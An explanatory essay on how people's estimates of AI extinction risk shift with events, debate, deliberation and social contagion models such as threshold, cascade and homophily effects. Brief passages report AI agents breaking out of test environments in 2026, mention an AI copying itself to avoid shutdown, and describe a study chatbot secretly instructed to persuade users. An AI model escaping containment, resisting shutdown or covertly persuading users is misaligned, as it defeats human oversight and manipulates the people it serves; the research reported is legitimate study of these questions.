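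Real audiences can be much more skewed than the readers in this town. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50%, compared with the AI researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to self-selection.

Communities can also pull their members towards a shared view. Someone who joins an AI safety fellowship spends months among people who think the danger is serious, and may come to agree out of respect, friendship or concern for their career. An engineer whose colleagues laugh at the idea faces the opposite pressure. People also pick up vocabulary from those around them, so knowing an obscure term may depend as much on someone's friends as on their reading. One such term in Field's survey was "coherent extrapolated volition",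 the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Only 8% of the experts knew it at least fairly well.

All three processes could operate at once. A worried student might join a reading group, find some of the arguments convincing and then become more certain because everyone else in the group agrees. Studies that follow the same people over time can at least record what they believed before they joined. To separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the group, researchers would also need to study people who read the same material alone.

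## What happens when people spend hours or weeks on the question

Few studies have questioned the same people before and after a long discussion of extinction risk from AI. In the two most relevant, an hour-long event at Harvard raised the audience's estimates of the risk, but two months of organised argument between worried and sceptical forecasters left the two groups almost as far apart as before.

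### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people heard Nate Soares, MIRI's president, summarise the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing will understand human values better. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. Attendees answered an anonymous online poll before and after the event. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares was helping to assess his own persuasiveness.

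In the main question, respondents estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies carry on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both polls, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of two people.

The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The median is the 45th-highest of the 89 answers, so it can jump 20 points when only a few people move to the next range. The average rose about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

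People who had heard least about the subject changed most. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Heard or read about the argument before | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not given |
| A little | 15 | 9 (60%) | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 (39%) | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 (22%) | 24 | 1 | +3 |
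| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 (20%) | −4 |

Ten experts are too few to show that expertise makes people less likely to be persuaded by the argument. If each had the same 22% chance of moving up as people who had heard "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of them did (0.78^10). The difference between newcomers and everyone else is clearer, but the poll asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot may have concluded that they had known only "a little" before, which would put some persuaded people in the newcomers' row.

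These newcomers were also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and before the evening began they thought the danger about as likely as the self-described experts did. A newcomer who starts at 3%, like Maureen, might react differently. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the final figure of 70% about what the public would believe after hearing Soares.

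The study had no control group, but an hour is too short for outside news to explain the change, so something about the evening probably caused it. It could have been the arguments, the mood of the room, or a wish to give the answer the speaker obviously wanted. Forty attendees answered only the first poll, and those who left early may have been less impressed. Separating the effect of the arguments from that of the wish to please would have required a second speaker arguing the opposite case.

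Attendees also became more confident in their estimates. The share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%, and people who raised their estimates also tended to gain confidence. Kestin and Soares treat this as evidence that people were updating their beliefs. But psychologists have found that both confidence and judged likelihood can rise without new evidence.

### Why imagining a disaster makes it seem likelier

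Just before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In his results, published in 1978, those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory did, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind, and imagining the event makes that easier.

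Explaining an event can have the same effect. In 1977, Lee Ross and his colleagues gave students the case history of a psychiatric patient and asked them to explain why the patient might later have done something specific, such as run for political office. The students then judged that event more likely, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical.

Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and proposed a more general account. To imagine or explain an outcome, a person has to treat it as true for a while. Meanwhile, they notice facts that fit it, read ambiguous facts in its favour and stop looking for alternatives. When the exercise ends, they don't fully return to their earlier view. One remedy Koehler noted is to ask people to explain the opposite outcome.

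A talk on AI extinction encourages this exercise, because listeners have to suppose that a hostile superintelligence exists to follow what it would do next. Kestin's objections may have partly offset its effect. Nobody knows how much of the 6-point rise came from imagining the scenario, since the classic experiments lasted minutes and concerned much more ordinary events.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and their colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. Doing so made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver. This may matter for AI, because several critics of the extinction claim complain that nobody can describe how it would happen.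 If Maureen tries to picture every step and gets stuck at the third, her estimate could fall from 3% to 1%.

### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, has twice tried to bring opposing forecasters together. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated risks to humanity and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. The extinction estimates by AI experts and superforecasters that Grace and colleagues cite come from this tournament. For AI catastrophe, a wider category than extinction, the median estimate was 12% among the experts and about 2% among the superforecasters. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

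Some commentators thought the participants had not really engaged with the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many were hearing them for the first time, in the middle of a dozen other questions. The Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

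The Institute chose 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the worried group. The sceptics questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and read a long series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's position.

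Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Average at start | Average at end | Median hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 31 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 80 |

The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the group's median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and the group's average fell, so there was no consistent shift.

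The concerned group changed more. Six members lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were taking AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. These three would probably have changed their minds without the project. Only one of the six clearly cited a point about the evidence, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

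Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate, because by the end each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as its opponents did. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

Despite their different estimates, both groups put the chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 at about 90%. Both also thought that AI could well cause extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery over the next thousand years, with median estimates of 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

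Rosenberg and colleagues identify three other causes of disagreement: how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult for a very advanced AI, and how well society will respond. These disagreements reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out when a cleverer species arrived. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of debates on the Lex Fridman Podcast, likewise traces the dispute about existential risk mainly to different assumptions about cause and effect.

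Both sides used the same form of argument. Sceptics said that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, while concerned participants said that survival would require many separate things to go right. If five independent things each have a 50% chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. The risk of extinction is therefore about 3% if extinction requires all five, and about 97% if survival does. People who spend longer on the question can keep adding steps to whichever list they started with.

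The results apply poorly to the general public, because the Institute chose people who strongly disagreed, and the sceptics had already taken part in the 2022 tournament. Scientists who test rival theories together seem more open to changing their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that the answer was complicated.

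The forecasts also predate most of the recent progress in AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Anyone whose low estimate of extinction risk depended on slow progress therefore has a good reason to reconsider, though this doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction.

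### Thinking about it alone

Most people think about AI extinction alone, without an assigned opponent. The social psychologist Abraham Tesser found that private thought tends to push people further in the direction they already lean.

In an experiment that Tesser and a colleague published in 1973, participants listened to a recording of a supposed partner who came across as either likeable or unpleasant. Some then thought about the partner for a few minutes, while others did a distracting task. Those who had thought about the partner liked the likeable one more, and the unpleasant one less, than the distracted participants did. In a 1978 review of such experiments, Tesser explained that this happens because people who think about something recall and invent details that fit their first impression, and reinterpret those that don't.

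The effect depends on how much people already know about the subject. In a 1977 experiment, men's opinions of football tackles became more extreme with thought than women's did, and the reverse was true for fashions. Tesser's explanation was that people need organised knowledge to produce a series of thoughts that all support the same view. Dennis, the roofer, has five loosely connected considerations about AI and would soon run out. An engineer who has spent ten years gathering reasons to think AI is overhyped could continue for hours and become more certain.

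The forecasters knew a lot, but their views did not become more extreme. This may be because an opponent on the regular calls kept raising points that a person thinking alone would leave out.

### Panels of ordinary citizens

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are meant to show what ordinary people would think if they had time to learn about a subject. Organisers recruit a cross-section of the population, provide briefings, let people question experts and have them discuss the subject in small moderated groups. In a deliberative poll, participants answer the same questions before and after, and organisers often survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. An assembly usually ends with recommendations. Several of these events have dealt with AI, but before-and-after figures on extinction risk are hard to find.

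A Swiss citizens' assembly on AI came fairly close to the subject of extinction risk. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports that the organisers, from a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 who answered a survey, 63% were worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were worried about job losses. The organisers then chose 40 of 177 volunteers by weighted lottery, and these 40 met for four days in November 2025.

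The 40 participants agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, money for retraining, a label for work made by humans and a task force on cybercrime. None mentions extinction. The closest passage is a request in the preamble for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves. On average, the participants viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the beginning.

Nobody seems to have presented the 40 citizens with the case for or against extinction risk, so it would be wrong to conclude that they considered it and dismissed it. The main expert presentation covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources it needs and Swiss projects, and two members of parliament discussed regulation and data security. The host also does AI research, although participants rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

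People also became more positive about AI in larger exercises. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a multi-country forum with a control group of about 1,000 people. In several countries, participants saw considerably more benefit in AI after deliberating. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. But people can expect AI to improve medicine and still fear that it will kill them, so we can't infer from their greater enthusiasm for its benefits whether their fears changed.

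The organisers' choice of topic largely determines what participants discuss. In October 2025, 202 Americans from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, where they discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing. But even people who meet to discuss danger may turn to problems that a legislature can solve. Another group met for five weeks to study the risks of AI, and the first recommendation in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026) concerns the water and energy that data centres use.

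In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes that an assembly representing the diversity of humanity, independent of AI companies and national governments, should decide how fast the technology advances. That question is closely related to extinction risk, so the organisers could test whether taking part changes belief by asking members to estimate the risk on the first and last days, and asking a control group on the same dates.

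### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Weeks of contact with a subject can involve very little thought about it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, demonstrated this with an economic policy, universal basic income, under which the government pays everyone a regular sum. They built a chatbot and recruited voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups:

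- one used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks;
- one used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the person's view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally;
- one used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against the person's view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert arguments had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

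Many people in the covert group hardly encountered the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of their conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. When it did come up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity can't fully explain the smaller effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who saw the covert arguments, the effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject saw over twice as many persuasive messages as others, but their views did not change more.

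The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the open conversation, because people answered the questions straight after it. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, 13 of the 21 points would remain, still far more than 1 point.

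Someone who has seen AI extinction mentioned in passing for three years may therefore have had less exposure to the argument than someone who spent an hour on it at Harvard. The comparison with basic income is inexact, since basic income is a policy and extinction is a prediction. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and the same is probably true of AI extinction.

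### When more time should raise, lower or harden belief

More time should raise belief most among people like Dennis, who have no settled view, if they spend it listening to a clear case for the danger. They have much to learn and few objections ready, and to follow the argument they have to imagine that it is true. If Dennis spent that time with a persuasive sceptic instead, his belief would probably fall. We can't tell from the Harvard newcomers which effect is larger, because they heard an advocate for only one side.

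People who start with a high estimate have more room to lower it, especially if they have overlooked a step. Maureen's brother puts the chance of extinction at 40%. Suppose he then reads about how hard it would be to kill the last few thousand survivors, which he had never considered, and decides that an AI catastrophe would have only a 50% chance of killing them. His estimate should fall to 20% (0.4 × 0.5). Good news can also lower an estimate without any new argument, as it did for the three forecasters encouraged by the response to GPT-4.

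Belief is most likely to harden when people already know a lot and think about the question alone or with friends who agree with them. A pollster who asks only for a probability could miss this, because someone who said 5% hesitantly last year and says 5% with complete certainty now would seem unchanged, despite being much harder to persuade. At Harvard, confidence rose even among people whose estimates stayed the same.

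Events may matter more than further discussion to people who have already heard the arguments. Theory seldom moved the sceptical forecasters, but they said they would take the danger more seriously if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Both groups would also have a strong reason to reconsider if their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that surprising new evidence has appeared. In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments. These incidents are closer to the evidence the sceptics described than anything they could have seen in 2023, though an AI that escapes a test is still far from one that nobody can shut down.

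## How a belief can spread because others are seen to hold it

The forecasters who argued for two months agreed that a trusted colleague's change of mind would be a good reason to reconsider their own views. That is true if the colleague has seen new evidence. But if colleagues only copy one another, the first opinions of two or three people could make a whole profession start or stop worrying about AI. Social scientists have built several models of how beliefs and behaviour spread in this way. People often call all of them "social contagion", but the models make different predictions, and some cover only what people say in public.

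### Waiting for others to go first

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. Thresholds depend on what a person stands to gain or lose by joining. A rioter is less likely to be arrested in a large crowd, for example, so a timid person waits for one. The model applies to any choice between two options whose drawbacks or benefits depend on how many others choose each one, such as going on strike, walking out of a boring lecture, or telling colleagues that AI might kill everyone.

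Suppose a crowd of 100 people has one person with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without any encouragement. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

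The general rule is

share who have joined at the next step = F(share who have joined now)

where F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried a more realistic crowd of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When he increased the spread of the thresholds, the final number of rioters crept up to about six. Then, at a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. Nothing about the average person had changed.

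A friend's decision to join can count for more than a stranger's. Suppose someone will join a riot once 50% of the crowd has, and sees that 48 out of 100 people have joined. If this person knows 20 of the 100, 15 of those friends have joined, and each friend counts as much as two strangers, the weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, which is enough for this person to join.

Chance also affects how many people riot. If each crowd is a random sample of 100 people from a city with evenly spread thresholds, there is a 37% chance that it contains nobody willing to start a riot, and a 14% chance that it contains one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. About half of these crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, and some of the others would produce a large riot, even though the city's mood was the same.

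Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020), Michael Macy and Anna Evtushenko let people act slightly at random, so that someone with a threshold of 2 would sometimes join after seeing only one rioter. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, because one missing threshold no longer stopped the chain. A riot could also start by accident in a group where nobody was willing to start one. Granovetter's example therefore shows that a small gap can stop a chain, but not that it usually would.

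A researcher who suspects a threshold process should look for groups with similar private attitudes but very different behaviour. In an office where nobody mentions AI extinction, 99 people might be willing to talk about it as soon as somebody else does. The model does not explain how they formed those attitudes.

### Copying people who may know more

In an information cascade, people look at others' choices to find out what is true. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that sensible people can all reach the wrong answer this way.

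Suppose a danger is either real or not, with equal odds at the start. Anna, Bill, Carla and many others each get one private clue, which is right two times in three. They then take turns announcing "real" or "not real". Everyone hears the earlier verdicts but not the clues behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Anna has only her clue, so she announces what it suggests. Bill can work out her clue from her verdict. If his clue agrees with hers, he repeats her verdict. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. If the danger is in fact real, the possibilities are:

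| Anna's clue | Bill's clue | Probability | Both say "real" | They disagree | Both say "not real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 4/9 | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Real | Not real | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Not real | Real | 2/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Not real | Not real | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Total | | 1 | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |

Suppose Anna and Bill have both said "real", but Carla's clue points to "not real". If the danger is real, the probability of two "real" verdicts followed by a misleading clue for Carla is 5/9 × 1/3 = 5/27. If it is not real, the probability of the same verdicts followed by a correct clue is 2/9 × 2/3 = 4/27. The chance that the danger is real is therefore 5/(5 + 4), or about 56%, so Carla should say "real" and ignore her own clue.

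Carla would have said "real" whatever her clue was, so her verdict gives the next person no new evidence. That person is in the same position as Carla and also says "real", as does everyone after them. Even if a million people agree, their agreement is based only on Anna's clue and perhaps Bill's.

If Anna and Bill disagree, their verdicts cancel out and Carla starts again as if she were first. Each pair therefore has a 5/9 chance of starting a correct cascade, a 2/9 chance of starting a wrong one and a 2/9 chance of starting none. The crowd eventually settles on the wrong answer with probability (2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%. A person relying on one clue would be wrong 33% of the time, so the crowd is only slightly more accurate. If 101 people had instead written down their clues and taken the majority view, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

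People do behave like this in simple experiments. In 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt asked students to guess which of two urns the experimenters were drawing balls from. Each student saw one ball, which pointed to the correct urn two times in three, and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses favoured one urn strongly enough to start one.

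The cascade is also easy to break. Suppose a million people have said "real", and then a newspaper publishes a report that says "not real" and is right only 60% of the time. Someone whose own clue also says "not real" should now put the chance that the danger is real at 5/11, or about 45%, and say "not real". Someone with the opposite clue should still say "real". People are using their own evidence again, and a new cascade could form in either direction. The report is weaker evidence than a single private clue, but it can break the cascade because so little evidence started it.

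Such a belief is fragile only if people realise that most of the crowd was copying. Someone who treats a million verdicts as a million independent judgments would dismiss the newspaper report and keep the false belief.

Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible real example from a New Mexico village. Among 84 growers, the share using a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers decided the new corn tasted worse. This is consistent with a cascade that broke, but each family could also have eaten the corn and decided this on its own.

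The results also depend on what people can see. If Anna and Bill explained their reasons, Carla could add her clue to theirs, and a long enough run of contrary evidence would eventually change the group's mind. Detailed answers also help, because a person at 51% looks the same as a person at 99% when there are only two possible verdicts. When people can choose from a continuous range, the group generally finds the right answer. AI researchers who publish their estimates of extinction risk as percentages, with reasons, should therefore be less prone to this kind of cascade than people who only see who has signed a statement. Order matters too, because if the best-informed person speaks first, everyone else in the model copies that person and the group learns nothing from what the others know.

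People can also see when others do nothing, so a cascade can spread calm as well as alarm. This may have happened in a famous experiment in which people stayed in a room that was filling with smoke. To identify a cascade in either direction, researchers could ask people what evidence they have for their belief apart from other people's opinions. In a cascade, the first people to adopt the belief should have some such evidence, and later adopters should mostly point to those first people.

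### When repetition makes a warning more believable

An event can also seem more likely because it comes to mind easily, as an election result did to Carroll's participants after they imagined it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes an "availability cascade", in which this mental shortcut combines with two social processes. People who know little about a subject adopt what others seem to believe, and people say what others want to hear, whatever they think in private. Both processes make a claim about a danger more common in public discussion, so people recall it more easily and find it more plausible, and more of them repeat it.

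One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in the state of New York that was built beside a buried chemical dump and became national news in 1978. They think the public's alarm went well beyond the scientific evidence. They describe an imaginary resident who at first thinks that the press and her neighbours are overreacting. She can share her doubts with other sceptics, and she finds some sceptical views in the newspapers. As the alarm grows, she meets fewer people who will admit to doubts, and she starts to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Eventually she joins in, which leaves the remaining sceptics with one fewer ally. Over time, people who hid their doubts may lose them.

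Campaigners often start these cascades deliberately, by choosing vivid cases and giving them to journalists. Kuran and Sunstein call such people availability entrepreneurs, but do not assume they are cynical. Most of them probably believe their own warnings, partly because their friends do.

The loop works the same way whether a warning is true or false. It can create panic over a trivial risk, or draw attention to a serious problem that people had been too apathetic or embarrassed to discuss. It can also silence people who are right to be worried. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of a society where global warming is a serious problem but people treat anyone who says so as a fanatic. They also note that some serious risks get little attention, such as collisions with deer, which killed about 100 Americans in 1996 but got far less news coverage than industrial waste.

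A critic who calls concern about AI extinction an availability cascade may be right about how the concern spread, but this would not show that the danger is imaginary. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous could just as easily call years of public indifference a cascade of dismissal. People have to examine the arguments and the evidence about AI systems to find out whether the danger is real.

The best evidence of an availability cascade would be belief that rises with repetition when nothing new has been discovered. That is hard to establish for AI, because news coverage and the incidents it described both increased in 2026. More coverage also does not always change people's behaviour. The American media were full of warnings about AIDS in the 1980s, but many gay men were still having unprotected sex at the end of the decade, which Kuran and Sunstein attribute to strong desires and the norms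 of particular groups. A cascade can also stay within one group, such as a political party or an online forum, especially if outsiders distrust the people spreading the belief.

### Views that people hide

The Love Canal resident hid her doubts before she lost them. The economist Timur Kuran had earlier built a theory around such concealment, which he calls preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used it to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including the revolutionaries. A CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in spring 1978 that he doubted it would succeed.

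In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference and a public one, and chooses the public one by weighing two things:

satisfaction from a public position = reward from other people + comfort of being honest

The reward for supporting a side grows with the number of people who openly support it. People are also most comfortable when their public position matches their private one. They ignore how their choice affects the country, because one person's choice makes almost no difference. A person who hates the government will therefore still praise it if the opposition looks small enough.

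This gives each person a threshold like those in Granovetter's crowd, but Kuran also explains where the threshold comes from. The people who privately want change most find lying about their views hardest, so they speak out first. Each person who speaks out makes it safer for someone slightly less committed to do the same.

In one of Kuran's examples, 20% of people privately want the opposition's entire programme, yet nobody supports it in public, because everyone expects to be alone. Private views could move further towards the opposition without anyone saying so. But if people came to believe that more than 15% were on the opposition's side, the most committed would speak out, others would follow, and eventually everyone would support the opposition in public. A larger protest than expected could create that belief. Afterwards, historians would find plenty of evidence of discontent and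 conclude that the revolution had been inevitable.

Such conditions may not occur often. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used computer simulations to test Kuran's theory, which has to explain why revolutions of this kind are possible but rare.

Kuran's distinction is especially useful for surveys. If people had been hiding their views, an anonymous poll taken before their public statements changed should already show those views. The public statements should then change sharply while the anonymous answers stay about the same. Polls taken only afterwards are less useful, because people who have switched sides have a reason to say they always agreed.

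The Center for AI Safety described something similar when it said that it wrote its one-sentence statement partly because people found it difficult to voice severe concerns. A related problem is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but think that few others do. Elsey and Moss's 2023 survey gave no sign of this among the American public, since respondents on average overestimated how many others thought extinction likely. It could still exist in particular workplaces. A member of an AI safety group may keep quiet about doubts for the same reasons that an engineer at a company full of sceptics keeps quiet about worries.

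### Hearing it from several people

A person can catch a cold or learn a piece of news from just one other person, which sociologists call simple contagion. Many people need more than one source before they take up something costly, strange or embarrassing, and sociologists call the spread of such things complex contagion. Granovetter noticed that some people must hear a rumour from more than one person before they believe it enough to repeat it. Damon Centola, a sociologist who studies networks, later worked out how this need for several sources affects the spread of beliefs.

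If people adopt a belief only after two of their friends have, its spread depends on how friendships are arranged. Suppose everyone on a long street is friends with the two nearest neighbours on each side. If the people in houses 1 and 2 adopt the belief, the person in house 3 knows both and adopts it too. The person in house 4 knows those in houses 2 and 3, and so on to the end of the street. If everyone had the same number of friends scattered at random across a large city, almost nobody would be friends with both of the first two adopters, so the belief would stop there. News would travel faster through the scattered friendships, because people need to hear it from only one friend.

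Centola tested this in 2010 by inviting people to register for an online health forum and assigning them anonymous "health buddies". In some networks a person's buddies were also one another's buddies, and in others the links were random. About 54% of people joined the forum in the clustered networks, compared with 38% in the random ones. A belief that spreads this way should become common in tight groups, such as a workplace or a church, before it reaches people with only one contact in each group.

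A later experiment, *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), measured how large a determined minority has to be to change a group's behaviour. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, and both partners typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how large their group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

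The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name. Where confederates made up less than 25% of the group, few of the other participants switched, and those who did eventually went back to the old name, though occasional switching continued and on average 6% were using the new name in the final round. Where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most of the others adopted the new name. With 25% to 27%, final adoption ranged from 72% to 100%. In one pair of groups, the new name took hold only in the group with one more confederate.

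The experiment is not evidence that the Existential Risk Observatory's awareness series reached a tipping point when it passed 25% between December 2025 and August 2026. Participants were choosing a name for a face, which, unlike a claim about AI, can't be true or false. They also lost money whenever they disagreed with a partner, while Americans lose little by disagreeing with a stranger about AI. And the confederates repeated the same message in every conversation, which is very different from writing "AI" on a questionnaire.

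Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold. In their model, the threshold depends on how many past encounters people take into account, and a minority needs to be larger if people are attached to the old convention. Other researchers had proposed figures from 10% to 40%. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, which describes a large laboratory test of a threshold model, says that a lack of experimental data has made it hard to predict when a society will tip.

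If worry about AI spreads as a complex contagion, data on who knows whom should show that people with three worried friends are much more likely to become worried than people with one, even if the one friend repeats the warning three times. But this pattern has other possible explanations.

### Similar friends and the same news

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) lists six reasons why a boy called Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, or infected him with a parasite that removes the fear of falling. They may have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, because they belong to the same thrill-seekers' club, or because they both love roller coasters, which reflects an unrecorded taste for danger. Or the bridge may be collapsing. Stopping Joey would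 also tend to stop Ian only in the first two cases.

Homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends, can make a belief look contagious even if nobody influences anyone. Suppose half of a town's people are cautious and half are relaxed, and 90% of each person's friends are of the same type as that person. A frightening news story about AI worries 60% of the cautious people and 10% of the relaxed ones, and nobody discusses it.

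| | Chance that a friend is cautious | Chance that this person is cautious | Chance that this person is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is worried | 86% | 79% | 49% |
| The friend is not worried | 31% | 35% | 27% |

A worried friend is probably cautious (0.30 ÷ 0.35 = 86%), so the friend's friends are probably cautious too, and cautious people are more likely to be worried. A researcher would therefore find that people with a worried friend are almost twice as likely to be worried, even though the friends had no effect on each other.

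Measuring more traits helps only if the researcher measures the right ones. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a careful study of how an online service spread among users of a messaging program. The study compared people who were similar on 46 traits, but an unrecorded trait could still have influenced both their friendships and their interest in the service.

Another proposed solution relies on one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should flow mainly from Joey to Ian. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used this reasoning in 2007 to argue that obesity spreads between friends. But Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anyone, and found that one friend's behaviour could still predict the other's better than the reverse. Shalizi's reading list, *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, includes a 2023 method intended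 to address this problem by estimating people's hidden traits from the pattern of their friendships.

National polls are even less informative because they don't record who knows whom. A sudden rise in concern could be a cascade, or many people could have reacted separately to the same event. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that if everyone responded to new information in the same way, opinion would shift all at once without any cascade. A gradual rise could also happen without one, since some people follow the news daily and others hear about it weeks later. If the rise speeds up, the cause could be more frequent or more alarming news.

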